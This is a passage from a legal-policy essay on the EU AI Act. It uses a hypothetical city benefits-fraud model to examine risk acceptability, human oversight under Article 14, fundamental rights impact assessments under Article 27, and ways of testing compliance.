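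*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* looks for that guidance in existing principles: precaution, proportionality and the safety rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the last of these, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose the supplier could prevent 40 needless investigations a year by spending €10,000 on better data, and two more by spending another €500,000. The rule would require the first improvement but probably not the second. The rule helps because applying it means checking what else the supplier could have done, much as in the necessity step of the proportionality test. But someone must still decide what sparing an innocent person an investigation is worth, and the rule could allow a harmful system that nobody can improve cheaply.

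The argument for context is a convincing reason for the committee not to set a number, but a weaker reason for the supplier to set one, since the supplier often knows less about the context than the city does. The supplier may write its criteria before it has found a customer, and it has never met the applicants. The city must assess the effects on rights itself, but the model has already been built by then.

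Companies, by contrast, complain that the requirements are already excessive. *European AI Standards* (2025), by Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel, draws on interviews with 23 organisations and reports concerns about unclear requirements, the cost of compliance, particularly for small firms, and the short time between the standards' publication and the date the law applies. The interviews took place before any of the standards was final, so they are better evidence of what organisations feared than of what compliance costs. The Omnibus has since postponed that date, which partly addresses the complaint about time.

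These complaints are consistent with the first criticism. An engineer can check compliance with a fixed limit by running a test and comparing two numbers. A duty to develop and justify one's own limit requires a lawyer, evidence about society's values and perhaps a consultation. A large company can afford this and may value the freedom to set its own limit, but a small supplier may well prefer to be given a number. The city could write a maximum false positive rate into the contract, and the supplier could then use that figure as its acceptability criterion.

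## Can human oversight be specified, and does it protect rights?

If a supplier cannot remove a risk to applicants through design, it can rely on a person to catch mistakes. Of all the Act's requirements, human oversight under Article 14 comes closest to what most people would call "human-centric" design. In the city, the overseer could be a caseworker who reviews each application the model flags and decides whether to send it to an inspector.

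### What Article 14 requires

A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, marks no changes by the Omnibus. It lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

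| The overseer can | Example for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that the model often misjudges people whom the city has moved between shelters |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She forms a view of the file before she looks at the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of fraud |
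| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She cancels a flag and the city pays the applicant |
| Intervene or stop the system | She or her manager can halt the scoring |

The draft Act called for overseers to "fully understand" the system, which hardly anyone could have done. The final Act changes this to "properly understand" and adds that a stop function must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The largest change is that Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers who have competence, training and authority, and to support them. The draft mentioned these three qualities only in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

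Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes two amendments by Parliament that were left out of the final article. One would have required overseers not to interfere if doing so would increase risks or worsen the system's performance. The other would have required a design that allows a thorough investigation after an incident.

The Omnibus has since weakened the more general duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the text the European Union published, providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Article 26 still requires the city to choose trained overseers, but neither article specifies how much training is enough.

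Article 14 covers more systems than the older rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could try to escape that restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposed. Data protection authorities responded that the employee's involvement must be meaningful, and in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *Schufa* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A city whose caseworkers approve nearly every flag therefore also risks breaching data protection law, although it could argue that starting an investigation does not affect an applicant significantly enough for the rule to apply.

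### Features in the draft standards

Standards are supposed to turn these abilities into features. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), described prEN 18229-1 as a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since moved oversight to a new draft, prEN 18229-3, and the May 2026 edition of prEN 18229-1 covers only logging. The German standards body DIN opened the new draft for comment from August to October 2026.

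The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how the committee has divided up the subject. It distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly the overseer must react, on overload, on training material, and on what to do when a person cannot technically intervene in time. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping as separate functions. A supplier could specify them for the benefits model as follows:

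| Function | Possible requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The caseworker can open and decide a file without seeing the score | A tester completes a file with the score hidden |
| Override | She can cancel a flag, and no inspector receives the file | A tester cancels a flag and checks the inspectors' queue |
| Reverse | She can withdraw a file already sent, and the city releases any money it held back | A tester withdraws a file and checks the payment system |
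| Safe state | When someone stops the model, applications move to ordinary processing | A tester stops the model and checks that payments continue |

Designing for the last row takes more thought than adding a stop button. If stopping the model in a benefits office left hundreds of applications waiting, the safeguard would harm the people who depend on the money. The safe state there is a working manual process, which the supplier cannot build alone.

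Logs let someone check later what happened. CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires automatic records for identifying risks, monitoring the system after its sale and letting the deployer follow its operation. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must plan to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a supplier could record that a caseworker approved a flag without opening the file.

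However, the draft defines traceability mainly as being able to verify that the system worked as it did when the provider sold it. A log could meet that definition without including the caseworker's reasons. The draft's separate clause on recording who reviewed an output covers only remote biometric identification, so the city should ask for such records in its contract.

### What a product inspection misses

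An inspector can check in an afternoon whether the override works, but not whether the caseworker has the time, training and authority to use it well:

| Subject | Visible in the product | Dependent on the city |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the reasons for a flag | She has time to compare them with the file |
| Understanding | The supplier delivers training material | She can recognise a case that the model handles badly |
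| Override | A button cancels the flag | Her manager accepts that she uses it |
| Stop function | The model halts when someone presses the button | Someone has the authority to press it, and staff can take over |

Suppose the caseworker receives 50 flags in a working day of seven and a half hours. She has nine minutes for each. If checking an applicant's income and phoning about an odd figure takes 45 minutes, she can properly review only ten. Her incentives may also push her towards approving flags. If she cancels one and an overpayment later comes to light, her name is on the decision, but if she sends an innocent person to an inspector who finds nothing, probably nobody will ask her why.

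The city might try to monitor her by counting overrides. In the earlier example of a model that flagged 250 people, 155 flags were wrong. Two caseworkers who each cancel 100 of those flags could do very different work:

| | Cancels at random | Reviews carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Flags cancelled | 100 of 250 | 100 of 250 |
| Innocent people spared | 62 | 95 |
| Overpayments missed | 38 | 5 |

Both have an override rate of 40%. To tell them apart, the city would have to investigate a sample of the applications whose flags they cancelled. An override quota would be worse than no measure, since a caseworker could meet it without reading anything.

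Even a careful caseworker can miss discrimination because she sees one file at a time. The model discussed earlier wrongly flagged 20% of innocent people in one group and 5% in the other. In both groups, one flag in five was wrong, so she would have no reason to suspect a difference from the files she reviews. The difference appears only when someone also counts the innocent people who were never flagged, whose files are not in her queue.

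Her corrections could also widen the gap. If she cancels a quarter of the 100 wrong flags in group 1 and half of the 40 in group 2, then 75 of the innocent people in group 1 (15%) and 20 of those in group 2 (2.5%) still face an investigation. She has helped both groups, but an innocent person in group 1 is now six times as likely to face an investigation as one in group 2, up from four times.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

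The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report an experiment that ran in three stages in Italy and Germany in 2023:

1. The researchers recruited 528 people as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which represented work. They also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return, which represented repaying a loan.
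2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from about 92% to 85%.
3. They asked 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking to choose between two applicants, twelve times each. Some had no AI advice, while others saw grades from a fair or a generic model, with an explanation of how each characteristic counted. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

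The researchers told professionals with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The advice still affected their choices:

| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | Preference for women disappeared | No reduction in bias |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Disadvantaged Italians |

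The professionals did not follow the models blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, though this may partly be because the models had learned from the same applicants.

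The result points to a problem for oversight that warnings about automation bias don't cover. The professionals ignored much of the advice, but they did not selectively reject the discriminatory part, so even the advice's weak influence was enough to reverse their preference between women and men. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that the professionals' own preferences had about the same effect with either model as with none, so a fair model did not offset an overseer's bias.

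The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. The participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also wanted feedback on how their decisions had turned out. A caseworker lacks this feedback too if nobody tells her what the inspectors found.

The experiment differs from the benefits office in ways that could change the result. The professionals compared two people and had little at stake, whereas the caseworker judges one flag at a time and may fear blame. She can also phone the applicant for information the model lacks. The study casts doubt on the assumption that oversight removes discrimination, but it is weaker evidence for any particular error rate in a city.

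### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Other experiments show both tendencies. Laux cites work by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, or when they were experienced forecasters. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a human.

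The evidence from public administration is also mixed. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

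This makes training harder to design than Article 14 suggests, because the article mentions only over-reliance. If the city trains caseworkers by showing them the model's worst mistakes, they may start to reject good flags too, so training would have to teach them which flags to distrust. Automation bias is also difficult to prove in a single case, since nobody knows what the caseworker would have decided without the score. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, concludes that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

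### Green's critique

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of which were proposed or adopted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, but he finds that most of the research contradicts it.

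He explains the appeal of oversight through a dilemma for officials such as caseworkers, who should apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to each person's circumstances. An algorithm is supposed to provide consistency and a human reviewer flexibility, so a government that combines them appears to get both. If the reviewer cannot do her part, the government has a faulty algorithm that only looks safer because she is there. The agency can point to her to defend its purchase, and both the agency and the supplier can blame her when something goes wrong.

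Green wants governments to replace this assumption with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green would not allow algorithms that violate fundamental rights, even under human supervision.

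This criticism only partly applies to the Act, because oversight is just one of its requirements. A supplier cannot lawfully skip the work on data or accuracy by promising that a caseworker will check the results. But Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied, so a supplier could use it to justify leaving problems unsolved. It could write "a caseworker reviews every flag" in its risk file, assume that she will catch half of the mistakes, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Green's demand for evidence would be a good rule here, because the supplier should have to support that assumption.

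His conclusion is less convincing if it leads a city to ignore partial success. A caseworker who catches 40 of 100 wrong flags spares 40 people an investigation, even though she does not make a bad model acceptable. The model should also be compared with the process it would replace, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis, though he notes that researchers still dispute how strong these biases are. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He distinguishes first-degree oversight, in which a person helps to make the initial decision, from second-degree oversight, in which someone reviews or corrects it afterwards. The caseworker does the former, and an auditor who compares flags across groups does the latter. Both may lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux draws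 six principles from the way democracies limit their officials' power:

| Principle | Possible use in the city |
|---|---|
| Justification | The city publishes evidence that its caseworkers catch wrong flags |
| Periodical mandates | It changes its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide difficult cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | The auditor cannot also run the benefits office, and another body can check the auditor |
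| Justiciability and accountability | An applicant can appeal against a decision and challenge poor oversight |
| Transparency | The city explains in plain language what caseworkers do with flags |

These principles address the caseworker's limited view better than more training would, because an auditor can see the pattern that is missing from the caseworker's queue. Rotation improves auditors' independence but may reduce their competence, because an auditor who leaves after three years takes away knowledge of the system.

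Adding reviewers also helps less than it seems to. Suppose two caseworkers each catch half of the wrong flags, and either can cancel a flag alone. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75% of the wrong flags. But if each also cancels 10% of the correct flags, together they cancel 19%. If both see the same high score and trust it, their mistakes aren't independent, and the second reviewer may catch almost nothing new. The Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, with exceptions. Laux points out that two people are usually too few to gain much from combining judgements and suggests adding a third if the aim is greater competence.

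He also sees a limit to Green's demand for evidence. Researchers can count injuries, but they have to agree on what a fair result is before they can test whether overseers protect fairness.

### Testing the caseworker and the model together

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources, but every item could be met even if a caseworker approves everything. The alternative is an experiment that measures whether overseers detect and correct faulty outputs.

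For the benefits model, such an experiment could work as follows:

1. The city selects old applications that experienced inspectors have thoroughly rechecked, so that it knows which flags are wrong.
2. It gives some caseworkers the files with the model's flags and scores, and others the same files without them.
3. Both groups work under their normal time limits and decide which applicants to investigate.
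4. The city compares how many innocent people each group spares and how many overpayments it misses, both overall and for different groups of applicants.
5. It changes one thing, such as hiding the score until the caseworker has written down her own view, and repeats the test with new files.

Comparison with the group without scores shows whether caseworkers do better with the model than without it. The test also needs many files. If caseworkers cancel 60 of 100 wrong flags, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and comparing two groups of applicants would require even more files. Caseworkers may also be more careful than usual because they know the city is testing them.

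Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are expensive, require expertise in psychology and may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after the model or the staff changes. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Because the system affects people's rent money, the city has good reason to run at least one experiment before relying on its caseworkers as a safeguard.

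The oversight draft goes beyond raising awareness of automation bias by including a clause on testing for it. But the supplier has to show compliance before the sale, when it may not know who will review the flags or how many files they will receive. It can test the screen with a sample of caseworkers elsewhere and state the workload at which they performed well. If the city doubles that workload, the supplier's result no longer applies, and the city would have to repeat the test with its own staff.

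## Can an impact assessment do what a specification cannot?

A supplier can't know how many files each caseworker will review, or whether the city will keep paying an applicant's rent during an investigation, but the city can find out. Article 27 of the Act therefore requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. Unlike a specification, an assessment examines how a particular organisation's use of the system is likely to affect people.

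### What Article 27 requires

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess every high-risk use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must do so if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants usually has no such duty, although its system is also high-risk.

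The amended article, reproduced in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six elements:

| Required content | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model scores new applications, a caseworker reviews each flag, and an inspector visits the applicant |
| How long and how often | Every working day for three years |
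| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants, their partners and children |
| The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | Innocent people in one group face four times as many investigations, and some families miss their rent |
| How people will oversee the system | Each caseworker reviews at most ten flags a day |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | An official can halt an investigation and release withheld money within two days |

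The city then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products under the Act, by sending it the completed template. The city does not have to wait for approval. As a public authority, it must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. It updates the assessment if it considers that one of the six elements has changed.

In similar cases, the city may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work when two cities use the same model in the same way. But an assessment from a city that continues payments during investigations would be misleading for a city that stops them.

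Article 27 does not expressly require the city to show that it needs the model, or to abandon it if the risks are too high. Parliament's 2023 version included two rules that are not in the adopted Act. It would have barred deployers from using a system if they could not identify a detailed plan to reduce the risks, and it would have given representatives of the people affected six weeks to respond. Under the adopted Act, a city could describe a serious risk accurately, explain its complaints procedure and start using the model without breaching Article 27, although it might still breach the Charter.

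### The Omnibus and the draft template

The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the assessment to "complement" any data protection impact assessment that already covered some of the same matters. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), now lets the city refer to sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into this one.

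Another amendment makes it easier for the city to look for discrimination. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extends this permission to deployers. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the city may use real sensitive data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not work. The amendment does not require the city to investigate bias, so the city could choose not to collect the data and truthfully report that it had found no ethnic discrimination.

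The Commission's AI Office published a draft template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27. A separate notice explains which deployers must carry out an assessment, when, and how the assessment relates to the provider's duties. The AI Office is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool.

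The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template, and the two-month comment period at least partly meets that request. But a form that closely follows Article 27 may well omit the questions that Article 27 omits, including whether the city should use the model at all.

### Three assessments of the same model

The benefits model will probably go through three assessments, two of them by the city:

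| | Risk management under Article 9 | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Supplier | City | City |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before processing that is likely to create a high risk | Before first use |
| Main subject | Risks the supplier can reduce through design or information | Risks from processing personal data | Risks to people from this city's use |
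| Express test of necessity and proportionality | No | Yes | No |
| If a high risk remains | The supplier must judge it acceptable before selling | The city must consult the data protection authority | The city reports it |

The supplier judges its risks by its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually before it knows the city's procedures. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) compares the provider's and deployer's duties and describes the assessment as expert work that assessors repeat as the system and its setting change.

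The older data protection assessment is stricter in some ways. It requires the city to examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and, where appropriate, to ask for the views of the people whose data it uses. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from DPD en xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers, combines the two assessments. It puts its questions on necessity, proportionality and people's opinions in the data protection part. A city that used such a form could fill part of the gap in Article 27 through a cross-reference to that part.

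But copying has a disadvantage. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes a note in which Mantelero argues that viewing other rights through data protection categories "largely obscures the rationale" of the decision. Suppose the city lawfully reads an applicant's tax records, keeps them secure and then pays her rent six weeks late. A data protection officer might find nothing wrong with the processing, although the applicant could lose her home because of the delay.

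The city may soon have to reconcile two standard forms. The European Data Protection Board published a draft template for data protection assessments in April 2026, according to *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (Liebermann, 2026).

### How organisations assessed rights before the duty applied

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied what organisations were already doing, draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews concerned systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also held focus groups and interviews with 18 members of the public, which did not cover benefits.

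None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. They knew more about discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a 2020 report, but they often overlooked the rights most specific to their own work; for example, nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

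Their safeguards did not match the risks well either. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight, and FRA found little evidence overall about which safeguards work. This makes the fifth and sixth parts of an Article 27 assessment hard to write, because a city may not know how much harm the safeguards it lists prevent.

The sample is too small to show how common these gaps are across the EU. The interviewees also lacked the template and finished standards, and many were waiting for guidance. Even so, it matters that FRA found no structured assessment in any of the five fields, because these organisations were working with systems that can decide whether someone gets asylum or a job.

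People working with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. If the supplier decides that a system is not high-risk, Article 27 does not apply. The Act exempts some listed systems that only perform a preparatory task, and a supplier might argue that selecting files merely prepares for an inspector's decision. That argument should fail for the benefits model, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A supplier could also argue that a simple statistical model is not an AI system at all. FRA wants authorities to interpret the definition broadly, because simple methods such as logistic regression can also discriminate.

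### The Dutch assessment and HUDERIA

Several methods offer the structure that FRA found missing. Researchers at Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team with different kinds of expertise discusses and records its answers in four parts:

1. Why does the organisation want an algorithm, which public values are at stake, and what is the legal basis?
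2. Which data and what kind of algorithm will it use?
3. What will staff do with the output, and who will supervise them?
4. Which fundamental rights does the algorithm affect, and can the organisation justify this?

The last part has seven steps. The team identifies the rights, checks for specific laws, judges how serious the interference is and states the goals. It then considers whether the algorithm is effective, necessary and proportionate in its result. For the benefits model, the necessity step would require the team to consider random checks or a clearer application form. Unlike Article 27, the method builds much of the proportionality test into the assessment.

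The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA. According to FRA, its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the non-binding methodology in November 2024. It has four elements:

1. The team analyses the system's purpose, design and setting, identifies the rights at risk and decides how much further assessment it needs.
2. It works out who may be affected and how to involve them.
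3. It assesses how grave each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how probable it is.
4. It plans safeguards. It tries to avoid the harm first, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and compensates them if the other measures fail.

The team repeats the work as the system or its setting changes. The order of safeguards helps the city, which might otherwise offer compensation for late rent when it could have kept paying.

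### Mantelero's model

Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, led the group that developed a model in Catalonia, according to the data protection authority there, APDCAT. He also wrote Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for researchers who apply for EU funding, which its legal notice says is not official EU guidance. His method works roughly as follows:

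1. The assessors describe the system and its setting and identify the rights it could affect.
2. For each right, they rate the probability of harm, the share of people exposed, the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it. Each rating is low, medium, high or very high.
3. They combine the first two ratings into a likelihood and the last two into a severity. A table then gives the overall risk to that right.
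4. They choose safeguards and repeat the ratings.

Even the first step can go wrong if the list of rights is too short. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights in the Act and argue that AI can also affect other rights. Mantelero's note gives examples from 35 Charter articles.

Suppose the city plans to stop paying housing benefit while inspectors investigate. A team might produce these ratings:

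| Right | Probability | People exposed | Gravity | Effort to reverse | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private life and personal data | Very high | Very high | Medium | Medium | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Effective remedy | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Social and housing assistance | Low | Low | Very high | Very high | High |

The first row begins with "very high" because the model reads every application. In the last row, few families would lose their homes, but the city could hardly undo an eviction.

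If the city decides to keep paying until an investigation ends, the last rating can fall to low. The supplier could not have specified this safeguard in the software, because it concerns the city's payment rules. But the decision does not reduce the discrimination, since the model still flags innocent people in one group far more often than in the other. To address that, the city needs a better model or a different way of selecting applications.

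Mantelero's note does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights, and an average would be misleading here. If low counted as 1 and very high as 4, the four overall risks would average 2.75 before the city changed its payment rule and 2.25 afterwards. A manager might see progress and approve the model, although the discrimination was as bad as before.

The method is also becoming easier to use. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes free desktop software that rates four indicators for each affected right. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) combine a questionnaire with a matrix and try the method on a system for loans.

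Software can't supply the ratings themselves. In *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights*, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos look for criteria to judge how severe an impact is. In the city, one assessor might rate the interference with privacy as medium because staff keep the records secure, while another might rate it as high because applicants cannot refuse. With shared criteria, such as how sensitive the data are and how much the person depends on the city, they would at least discuss the same points.

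### Multiplying severity by probability

Many risk assessments use numbers instead of words and multiply severity by probability. Suppose both scales run from 1 to 4. An eviction has severity 4 and probability 1, and a needless home visit has severity 2 and probability 3. The team could also label the four severities 1, 2, 4 and 8 without changing their order:

| Harm | Score with severities 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score with severities 1, 2, 4, 8 |
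|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Needless home visit | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The visit ranks first with the original labels and the eviction ranks first with the new ones, even though nobody has learned anything more about either harm.

The ranking changes because the severities are ordinal: they show the order of the grades but not the distances between them. Multiplying the grades treats them as quantities. If *a* is the label for an eviction and *b* the label for a visit, the eviction ranks first only when *a* × 1 is greater than *b* × 3. The original labels make an eviction twice as bad as a visit, and the new ones make it four times as bad. Whoever chose the labels therefore decided, probably without realising it, whether losing a home is more than three times as bad as a needless visit. Alexy's weight formula depends on its scale in the same way.

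The probability grades cause a similar problem. If grade 1 means 1 applicant in 200 and grade 3 means 1 in 5, a visit is 40 times as likely as an eviction, although its grade is only three times as high. The city can correct this by using measured probabilities, but severity has no comparable unit.

Multiplying two grades from 1 to 4 also hides differences, because the 16 possible combinations produce only nine scores. A minor harm that is almost certain (1 × 4) gets the same score as a very severe one that is unlikely (4 × 1).

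If one harm is both more severe and more probable than another, it ranks higher with any positive labels that keep the grades in order. But if one harm is more severe and the other more probable, either can rank higher, depending on the labels. A team most needs help setting priorities in these cases.

With Mantelero's tables, someone must still decide what overall risk to assign to a harm with very high severity and low likelihood. But the tables make that choice visible, and a team can give reasons for it. The team could, for example, follow the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, under which companies that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe.

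Defenders of numerical scores can accept the mathematical objection and use the scores as prompts for discussion. If the city's lawyer gives a needless visit a 4 and the head of the benefits office gives it a 2, they have found a disagreement that they might have missed in a page of cautious prose. They can explain their ratings and record the reasons. The team could also repeat the calculation with different labels to see which priorities change. These are sensible uses of scores, but the defence fails if the organisation uses the multiplied score to make the decision. With a rule that risks scoring below 5 need no action, it would have dismissed the evictions.

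### Participation and box-ticking

The people who rate these harms have often never had an inspector visit their home. An official might rate a home visit as a minor inconvenience because it takes an hour. An applicant could explain that her neighbours now think she is a criminal, or that she lost a day's pay waiting for the inspector. The city would not find this evidence about severity in the model's test results.

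Article 27 doesn't require the city to ask her. A recital only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation.

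In *The AI Act*, Mantelero (2025) recommends a lean assessment that combines expert evaluation with the participation of people whose rights are at stake. The combination makes sense because a lawyer can identify a legal remedy that an applicant may not know she has, but may not know what a month without rent money is like. A short assessment also leaves more time to talk to people. But the city has to choose whom to invite. Lasek-Markey and Hogan stress intersectionality, the way characteristics such as sex and origin combine. A panel of Dutch women and migrant men, for example, could miss a problem that only migrant women face.

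Participation can also become a formality. Amsterdam, for example, continued with Smart Check against its Participation Council's advice. A city could guard against this by deciding before the consultation what happens if participants reject the system. It might promise to publish a reply and have the elected council vote before signing the contract.

The assessment as a whole runs a similar risk, because a city could use it to justify a decision it has already made. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is meant to help organisations, particularly public authorities, carry out meaningful assessments in five phases. Article 27 makes this difficult because it lets the city wait until just before first use, when it has already paid for the model and trained its staff. An assessment before the city invites suppliers to bid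 would be far more useful, because the city could then put the findings into the contract or decide to spend the money on a clearer form.

An outsider can look for box-ticking by comparing the city's plans before and after the assessment. If a long document lists several high risks but the plans stay the same, the assessment probably had little influence. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents produced under the Act when they need them for their work. Under the Omnibus, these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

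An equality body could use this power to compare the city's promises with the investigations it carried out. An applicant, who cannot use this power, can read the public summary and complain, but she may need a freedom of information request or a court case to see the full assessment.

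## Can tests show that an AI model respects rights?

An equality body that obtains the supplier's documents will find test results among them. Several research groups have tried to work out which tests would show that a system meets each article of the Act.

### From an article to a test

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* divides the rules for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Seven of the requirements follow the expert group's 2019 guidelines, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, documentation and record-keeping. Each activity is either a control, which checks a procedure or safeguard, or a test, which measures how something behaves. For non-discrimination, one chain runs as follows:

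| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 10 | Examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination |
| Requirement 5 | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Sub-requirement 5.2 | Fairness in algorithms |
| Activity 5.3 (a test) | Verify that developers apply fairness metrics across protected groups |

The chain does not specify the metric, the groups or the largest acceptable gap, and choosing these is the difficult part. Amsterdam's first model could have passed activity 5.3 because the city compared wrong flags across groups, even though the comparison revealed serious bias.

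Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls. So is the only activity that mentions fundamental rights, in which an assessor judges whether the system's design aligns with them. This classification is reasonable, but it means the legal question is almost the same at the bottom of the chart as at the top.

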